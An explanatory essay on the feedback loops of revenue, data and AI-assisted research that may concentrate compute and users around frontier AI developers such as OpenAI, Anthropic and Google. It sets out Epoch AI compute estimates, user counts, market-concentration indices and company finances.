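# The concentration of compute and users around frontier AI developers, and the feedback loop between people and models

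## The claim and the terms it uses

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Only a handful of companies do this, and they also run their models for very large numbers of people and use them internally to write software and do research. A common claim is that these activities reinforce one another. A better model brings in users, revenue and data; the company uses the revenue and data to build the next model; and that model helps its staff build the one after. If the claim is right, a company that gets ahead should find it easier to stay ahead, and users and computing capacity should concentrate around a few leaders. Some who make the claim also call the result a risk to everyone else.

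Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a piece of work. Both need compute. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, says in *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (Hindustan Times, June 2026) that a developer has to split its capacity between serving customers, training future models and open-ended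 research, so heavier demand from customers leaves less for the other two in the short term.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company. It may begin before public release, or happen without one, so the strongest existing model may not be on sale. An open-weight model has trained parameters that its developer publishes, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. People who run such a model on their own machines need not pay the developer or send it usage data, so their use may not add to the revenue and data that the feedback loop depends on.

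### Three linked cycles

The loop is easier to examine as three cycles that pass through the same model:

- Revenue: better model → more paying users → revenue and investment → more compute → better model.
- Data: more use → more data on what people want and where the model fails → better model → more use.
- Research: better model → faster or better research inside the company → better model.

The industry's history since 2022 fits the revenue cycle at least loosely. According to Epoch AI, the launch of ChatGPT led to hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue for frontier models, which set off an investment boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Investors pay for data centres in expectation of future revenue, so compute can grow before sales do, but revenue can also stop leading to more compute if investors change their minds.

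The data cycle uses records of what people do with the product: the requests they type, the answers they reject, and the corrections they make. A developer can study these records or train on them. But developers also employ people to find new sources of training data and to create it from scratch. The more data they can get in these ways, the less valuable a large user base is as a source of data.

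AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a small and fairly clear example of the research cycle. According to the Hindustan Times, it proposed a change in how Google spreads work across its data centres that saved 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power, and it found better ways to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Gemini, Google's flagship model, by 1%. These gains are modest, but they are relevant because an AI system freed compute and shortened training for a developer that uses both to make more AI systems.

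The cycles reinforce one another, but they also compete. A coding product that sells well raises money for new chips, but until those chips arrive, serving its customers takes up chips that researchers want to use.

### What positive feedback does and does not imply

Feedback is positive when the result of a change produces more change in the same direction. That alone does not imply runaway growth. Suppose that a first improvement in a model is worth 1 unit, on whatever scale one likes, and that its effects on revenue, data and research bring back a further improvement of 0.5. That half unit brings back 0.25, the quarter brings back 0.125, and so on. The gains add up to 2 and the loop dies out. In general, if every gain returns a share *r* of itself and *r* is below 1, a first gain *g* ends as

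*g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.9, the total comes to ten times the first gain. With *r* at 1.1, the total grows without limit. The first ten gains sum to about 16 units, and the first fifty to more than 1,100. A real loop may therefore do no more than double the value of each improvement, or it may grow without limit, and whether the total is limited depends only on whether *r* is below or above 1.

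The three cycles can cross that line together even if none crosses it alone. If the revenue cycle returned 0.5 of each gain, the data cycle 0.2 and the research cycle 0.4, each would fade out by itself, but together they would return 1.1. These numbers are invented, and adding them overstates the total because the cycles draw on the same stock of compute. The length of each cycle also matters. A gain that requires building a data centre takes much longer to come back than one that requires only a change to the training code.

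There is also no reason for *r* to stay constant. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 blog argument in which the economist Robin Hanson discussed sets of tools that people use to improve other tools in the same set. He thought that such bursts of mutual improvement contribute to ordinary progress but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy in a large and lasting way. In the terms of the example, *r* starts high and then falls as the easy improvements run out. Economists have built growth models around how fast it falls.

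### People in the loop, and loops without people

In a human-machine feedback loop, people use AI models to do work that leads to better models, either directly or through revenue and data. People choose the goals and judge the results. In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve their successors with no human contribution.

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from September 2026, found that some companies apply the second term to any feedback from AI to model improvement, and others only to a fully autonomous process. The process began long ago under the loose definition. Developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, according to John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. No company claims to have met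 the strict definition. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI describes its automated "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Both descriptions fit the human-machine loop, although the human share in Anthropic's case is evidently shrinking.

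One experiment shows how much automated research can achieve without either kind of loop. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, then an independent researcher, set an AI agent to shorten the training time of Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The Hindustan Times reports that his own work had brought the training time down to just over two hours; the agent reached one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and one hour and 39 minutes after five more. Karpathy picked the target and the measure of success but did not intervene during the run. Nanochat is far too weak to drive such an agent, so training it faster did not make the agent any better at its job.

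In practice, the two kinds of loop differ in speed. While people have to do some of the steps, those steps limit how fast the loop can run. Some look hard to hand over to AI, and the same article gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

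### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a partnership between people and computers is older than any of these companies. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared it to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work. His evidence was a record of how he spent his own working time in 1957, which he admitted was a poor sample. About 85% of his "thinking" time had gone into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership would be fruitful for about 15 years before then, though he said it might be 10 or 500.

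Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, added a feedback loop to this partnership. Working at the Stanford Research Institute, he proposed building computer tools for people who solve complex problems, starting with programmers. He gave nine reasons for starting there, including that it is easy to check whether a program works. The ninth was that the research itself required programming, so better tools for programmers would speed up the making of better tools. He called this a "positive-feedback (or regenerative)" possibility. Four to six people would first improve their own ability to do the programming their research required. Later, one group would build tools for the researchers, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", and a second group would turn the results into systems for the outside world. Engelbart later named the strategy "bootstrapping" and described how tools co-evolve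 with people's skills and procedures. A present-day developer that deploys models internally and sells related models to the public has much the same arrangement.

Three years after Engelbart's report, Good (1965) described a version of the feedback loop without people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make (passage reproduced on organism.earth's page of Good quotations). The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone in every intellectual activity, so it doesn't cover how a system that is excellent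 at code but poor at other parts of the job would affect the pace of research.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described a phase of "co-evolution" that he said had already begun, in which AI systems affect people and people then improve the AI. He also described a hardware cycle in which people build more computing power and run AI on it, and the AI works out how to build better chips. ChatGPT was still five years away, so his examples of influence were phones, social media feeds and search engines. He gave no measurements.

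Engelbart's project is also the closest thing to an early test. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its self-improving tools to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying something like this, though Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over anything. The team showed the public a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson argues that its tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools, because good tools need thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users. This is a serious objection to any claim that a small group could gain a large lead by working in private. It is a weaker objection when applied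 to a company with hundreds of millions of users, which may be able to collect many of those insights itself.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

A systemic risk is a risk that a failure or imbalance in one part of a system spreads to the whole, rather than staying with those who caused it. People who call the concentration of AI a systemic risk may have either of two quite different things in mind. (EU law has its own definition, which it ties to the capabilities of individual models.)

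One concern is dependence. If many people and firms rely on a few suppliers, an outage, a price rise or a shared flaw at one supplier affects all of its customers at once. Liberman and Liberman (2026) see the danger in compute, the layer beneath the products, because whoever owns it can influence what others build on it. They argue that a newcomer could always start another social network, as TikTok did, but nobody can build anything in AI without compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control roughly 63% of the world's cloud capacity.

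The other is control, meaning that a few people gain power over the rest. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an episode at Anthropic as a mild example of what he fears. The company had a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing model. It reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. He worries that an institution that controls access to the frontier may come to see itself as the frontier's rightful regulator. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a more extreme version of this worry in the Hindustan Times, warning that powerful AI could give supreme power to whoever builds it first.

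Dependence and power can each occur without the other. A town may depend on a single waterworks whose managers have neither the wish nor the means to run the town. Hanson's UberTool is the reverse case, since it would have almost no customers until it moved into everyone's market. The remedies also differ, because alternative suppliers and easy switching reduce dependence but do little about a company whose power comes from a model it has never released.

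### What decides the matter

The claim depends on three questions. Do more revenue, more use and more AI labour in research each lead to better models? Does each cycle compound, with every gain bringing another at least as large, or does it fade? Does it favour the leader over its rivals?

People tend to skip the last of these, but concentration depends on it. Hanson and Yudkowsky listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when earlier wins make later wins easier, when a few crucial design choices determine quality, and when a competitor's output quickly becomes its own input, a condition that Yudkowsky added. It narrows when information leaks and when competitors share standards, need supplies from one another, or can each settle into a different niche. All of these conditions apply to AI developers to some degree. A strongly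 compounding loop won't put the leader further ahead if its rivals are running the same loop at the same speed or can copy the results soon after they appear.

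## How much compute and how many users the largest developers have

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. It reported capacity, measured in electrical power, of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Outsiders have to estimate other developers' capacity from reported spending, leaked memos and the size of known data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, has made such estimates for five large US developers.

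Epoch AI's first estimates, from May 2026, were tentative. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, between 600,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI guessed that the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta each used roughly half of their parent company's compute. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave newer figures, with a central estimate and a 90% range for each developer. These figures cover research, training and inference together.

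| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figure, 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure in a leaked OpenAI memo, 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
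| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its Colossus data centres in Memphis |

*Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) leaves out Chinese developers because Epoch's staff know the US industry better, though they believe that these five developers had the most compute.

### From gigawatts to chips

Comparing 1.9 GW with the world's stock of chips requires knowing which chips the power runs, but developers rarely disclose this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore assumes that each year OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation. This seems reasonable because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips and reportedly keeps them for several years.

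The amount of compute that 1.9 GW can power depends a good deal on the mix of chips. With its share of the surrounding server equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. At 1.9 GW, OpenAI would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it used only H100s and about 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million lies between the two.

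It is also uncertain whether the 1.9 GW covers only OpenAI's computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the equipment alone. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, the total falls to just over 1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's spending provides a check that doesn't depend on the power figure. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at going rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for 2024 (506,000 from spending, 384,000 from power), but the 2025 estimate for OpenAI looks fairly solid.

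The figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. By the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total equivalent to around a million H100s is plausible.

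Compute use is harder to estimate for DeepMind and Meta because their parent companies also use AI chips for many other things. Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million were running. Alphabet, Google's parent, says that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Gemini for businesses. The model assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but the first two percentages are largely guesswork. The Meta estimate also relies on guesswork, and its makers call the key assumption "vibe-sy".

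We therefore can't tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. The ranking is also becoming outdated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, more than it reportedly spent in all of 2025. Anthropic didn't report its compute in gigawatts or by chip type in the filing, so we can't use it to check the estimates directly.

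### Less than half of the world's compute

The world total of 20 million H100-equivalents includes every chip sold by the end of 2025, but some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months after sale, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11% of the higher estimate and 15% of the lower one, which is how Epoch AI arrives at a share of 10 to 15%.

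In May it also concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September estimates add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is a little too high, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which are based on chips their parent companies had bought. So the conclusion still holds, but only narrowly if installation is slow.

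The rest of the compute probably goes to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models that other firms run, and models for images, biology and robotics. A large part goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. These systems are very profitable and may take about half of Meta's chips.

The leading developers had not used up the supply of computing power. A rival with enough money could in principle rent a large amount, although much of the rest is under long-term contract. But the leaders' share is rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and whether that can continue depends largely on revenue.

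### Owning, renting and controlling

The ranking is different when measured by ownership. Google comes first with about 25% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity that they rent abroad. Five US hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

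OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in this ranking because they rent nearly all their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google as of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so Google's 25% includes chips that Anthropic uses. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors own part of some data centres and others serve as collateral for loans.

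Developers do not always control the compute they use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is roughly half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which says Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. A company that trains a competing model could therefore take the chips back within three months.

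*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as risks in the prospectus for its public share offering. All three supply it with compute, compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. Anthropic warns that they could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it orders. The company has built software that spreads its work over four families of chips, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

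Anthropic has also begun to arrange its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct, though partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). These contracts also bind the owners, because they borrow against the tenant's promise to pay.

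A developer's model sometimes runs on compute that the developer doesn't rent. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and the chips it uses for this may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, which makes sense for judging how fast OpenAI can build its next model, because OpenAI probably can't move them to research. Epoch AI includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. This difference may shift the comparison between the two companies by 10 to 25%.

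### What counts as a user

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to figures from an OpenAI press briefing in December, reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The number grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and more than 900 million a year later, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

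Google's Gemini app has fewer users than ChatGPT, but the size of the gap is unclear. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, announced in October that the app had reached one billion users. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is a weekly figure, and everyone who opens an app in a given week also counts for that month, so its monthly figure must be at least that high. Gemini's average weekly count could be anywhere from about 230 million, if each user opened the app in only one week of the month, to one billion, if all of them came back every week. OpenAI reported monthly users in June and weekly users in December, so comparing those two numbers directly understates its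 growth.

ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, but that total combines personal subscriptions with seats that employers buy. In February 2026 OpenAI reported the two separately, with over 50 million personal subscriptions and over 9 million employer seats. The usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, including free ones. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November but did not split them into consumers and businesses.

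These counts probably also miss many people who use a model through another product, such as programmers whose coding tool calls Claude, or people who read an AI summary above their Google search results. The counts also overlap, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted as a user of each. Using several suppliers at once is called multi-homing, and it means that one can't add up the figures to calculate market shares.

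Anthropic appears to earn more than OpenAI, even though it has a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. Mediasat reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in its latest quarter and OpenAI's was $10 billion. Some of the difference may be due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models add little or nothing to OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI and Google have more users to learn from in the feedback loop, but customers pay Anthropic at least as much for models as they pay either of them.

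### Business customers

Anthropic had 40% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to a Menlo Ventures analysis cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Here the three leaders give

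40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

The remaining 12% adds almost nothing to the index if many small firms share it, and 144 if one firm has it all, so the index is between 2,770 and 2,914. A market split equally among three and a half firms would have about the same index. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. This market also exceeds the 2010 threshold of 2,500. The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers, and selling in a market above it is not illegal.

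Menlo's stake in Anthropic matters more for the ranking than for the index. If the three firms split the same 88% equally, the index would still be about 2,580. It can't drop below 1,800 as long as the three together hold at least 73.5%, whichever firm leads. Only a large error in the combined share would change the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that Brookings applies these percentages to a $37 billion market for enterprise customers. Anthropic's 40% would then be $14.8 billion, but Epoch AI cites a figure of $4.5 billion for the company's entire revenue in 2025. The percentages must be shares of something narrower, perhaps spending on direct access to models.

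Other sources only partly confirm Menlo's figures. Epoch AI, which has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, agrees with Menlo's order of the three but doesn't take the shares at face value. The research firm CB Insights, which Brookings also cites, found that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held over 70% of it. Those three shares alone give an index of a little over 1,600, noticeably lower than Menlo's shares imply. But Cursor relied largely on Anthropic's models at the time, so the coding tool shares overstated how much competition there was among the underlying models.

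### Concentration by layer

AI is most concentrated in the supply of chips, which most frontier developers don't sell. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or about two-thirds. That share alone adds more than 4,200 points to a concentration index of chip suppliers. Some developers depend on Nvidia more than others. OpenAI's fleet was mostly Nvidia chips, while Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's.

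Ownership of the chips, and with it much of the cloud business, is less concentrated, since the largest owner has a quarter. Developers' use of the chips is less concentrated still. Sales are much more concentrated. Three companies have nearly 90% of business customers, by Menlo's figures, and two consumer apps have at least a billion users each, though using more than one app may leave people freer to switch than those totals suggest.

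A developer with perhaps a ninth of the world's running compute has the world's most popular AI product. The leading model companies have not bought up all the chips, so something else must keep their number small. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, attributes it to the cost of developing models, according to Brookings. If he is right, a rival could be unable to spend the minimum needed to compete even when plenty of compute is for rent.

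Measuring each layer separately also hides the firms that appear in several. Google designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, rents it out, trains a frontier model, runs a consumer app with a billion users and sells to businesses. It also invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers, yet the index of 2,770 is calculated as if the two were unconnected. Counting them as a single firm would raise the index to 4,450, but that would go too far, since they compete for the same customers. The right number is presumably somewhere between these figures, and nobody outside the companies knows enough about the terms of their deals to say where.

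## How revenue buys compute and compute brings in revenue

Amodei attributes the small number of frontier developers to the cost of developing a model, an explanation that depends on a training run being a fixed cost. A developer pays for the run before the model earns anything, and pays the same amount whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Serving users is a running cost that grows with use. Revenue left after serving costs can go towards the next run, and investors add money if they expect the next model to earn more.

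Fixed costs favour a developer with many users because they are spread over more use. Developers measure use in tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run costs $5 billion. If the model handles 10¹⁵ tokens before a newer one replaces it, the run costs $5 per million tokens. If it handles 10¹⁴, the run costs $50 per million.

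Now suppose serving costs $1 per million tokens and both developers charge $10. The larger one earns $10 billion, spends $6 billion and has $4 billion left for its next model. The smaller one earns $1 billion and loses $4.1 billion. To break even, it would have to sell about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, more than half of the larger developer's volume. It could instead train a cheaper model or persuade investors to cover the loss until it has more users.

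### Train once, deploy many

Scale may also make compute more productive, an argument Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many". A developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model, so each copy gets more done. Companies that employ people can benefit from better methods too, but they can't copy a trained employee.

To put a size on the effect, Epoch AI writes output as a function *f*(*T*, *I*) of training compute *T* and inference compute *I*, and makes two assumptions. One is that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I* for some function *g*. The other is that a developer can exchange training compute for inference compute. If it divides *T* by any number *x*, it can keep output the same by multiplying *I* by *x*ᶜ, where *c* is a positive constant. Setting *x* equal to *T* gives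 *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*ᶜ), so output is proportional to

*I* × *T*ᶜ.

Developers do make such exchanges. They can train a small model for longer than would make sense if only training compute mattered, which reduces the compute needed for each later answer. They can also let a weaker model write out its reasoning or make many attempts at a problem, which saves training compute but uses more per answer. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute would then quadruple output. Even with *c* at 0.5, output would rise about 2.8-fold.

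The formula implies that total output can fall when compute is less concentrated. If ten equal developers share the compute that one developer could have used alone, and *c* is 1, each produces a hundredth as much as the single developer would, and together they produce a tenth. The total is lower because each has to train its own model with a tenth of the compute. The formula leaves out anything that competition adds, such as different ideas about how to build a model.

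Epoch AI also notes that the argument has limits, because developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude. Returns can still increase if a developer keeps the two in rough proportion, but not forever, since producing a token takes at least about one arithmetic operation. The calculation also holds prices constant. A developer that quadruples its output may have to charge less to sell it, so its revenue could grow much less than its output.

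In a toy model from the same analysis, AI systems make the chips they run on, all output goes into more chips, and chips never wear out, so the stock of compute grows at an accelerating rate. Real developers have to earn or borrow the money for chips and wait for someone else to make them, and these two steps cause most of the trouble with the revenue cycle.

### From lower costs to a tipped market

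In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra analysed how this cost structure affects competition. They found fierce competition among the leading developers of language models, but thought that economies of scale and scope could push the market towards concentration. Economies of scope arise when one product serves many purposes. A general model can write code, translate and summarise contracts, so its developer can spread the cost of one training run over several markets, while a developer of a specialised model has to recover its costs from a single market.

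They examined two dangers in particular. One is market tipping, the point past which a lead reinforces itself until one or a few firms hold nearly all of the market. In the invented example above, the larger developer has $4 billion towards its next model and the smaller one is in debt. If the larger developer's next model attracts some of the smaller one's users, the gap widens with every round. The market might not tip if customers use several suppliers at once, or if investors keep paying for the weaker developer's training.

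In vertical integration, one company owns successive stages of production. A company that owns chips, data centres and a model can save money by designing them together. It can also give its own model priority when compute is scarce, or raise the price rival developers pay. Korinek and Vipra worry that power at one stage can spread to the next.

Investment can create some of the same ties without ownership. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI developers and count the developers' spending on their clouds as revenue. Part of the money in the revenue cycle therefore comes from the suppliers themselves, so sales between suppliers and the developers they invest in are weaker evidence of demand than sales to outside customers. The three companies also report increases in the value of their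 stakes as profit. Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 included a $16.8 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic.

### What the accounts disclose

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best available view of the cycle inside a frontier developer. OpenAI has filed confidentially, and Altman has said its offering won't come this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
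|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and sales partners' fees. Spending on research compute rose about fivefold but fell steeply as a share of revenue, much as expected from economies of scale. Tom's Hardware estimated part of the split because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute. Scarcity may also have raised the margin, since customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply.

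In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to buying extra capacity at short notice. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) that these quarterly results are unaudited.

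Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor guide to its business. About $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments worth more, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic took in $5.6 billion more cash than it spent over the same months, by the measure Business Today cites.

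OpenAI's finances are considerably worse, though its figures are less reliable. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion for 2025, from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and close to half of its costs went to Microsoft. A more recent headline in Business Today puts its losses at $10.9 billion, apparently for the quarter in which it had $10 billion in revenue. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on investors, while Anthropic, the other of the two largest independent developers, currently roughly covers its costs.

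### How fast a developer's share could grow

If revenue keeps buying compute faster than the world adds it, the leaders' share rises. The share after *t* years is

*s*(*t*) = *s*(0) × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ,

where both growth figures are yearly multiples. Epoch AI works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third annually. It doubles in about two and a half years and after five reaches

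20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%,

which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%.

Epoch AI calls this illustration naive. After about 5.6 years, the formula puts the two leaders' share of world compute above 100%. Even before then, because the world total includes the leaders, their faster growth leaves less room for everyone else's. Everyone else's compute can grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.28-fold in the fifth, although Google, Meta and many others would still want more. The leaders would also have to outbid current users of compute, many of whom hold long-term contracts.

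The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If the two leaders grew 3.5-fold a year and the world threefold, their share would be 43% after five years, but if they grew 3.2-fold, it would be 28%. Epoch AI had only a few years of data, which it said was not enough to establish a stable trend. OpenAI's plans suggest some slowing. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold before. With better chips, its computing power would grow faster than its power capacity.

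### Where the cycle can break

The supply of chips limits how much compute revenue can buy. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that hourly rental prices for graphics chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Three manufacturers also make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. When supply is this tight, some of the extra revenue raises the price of existing capacity instead of adding to it. A shortage may still help the richest developers if it prices smaller ones out.

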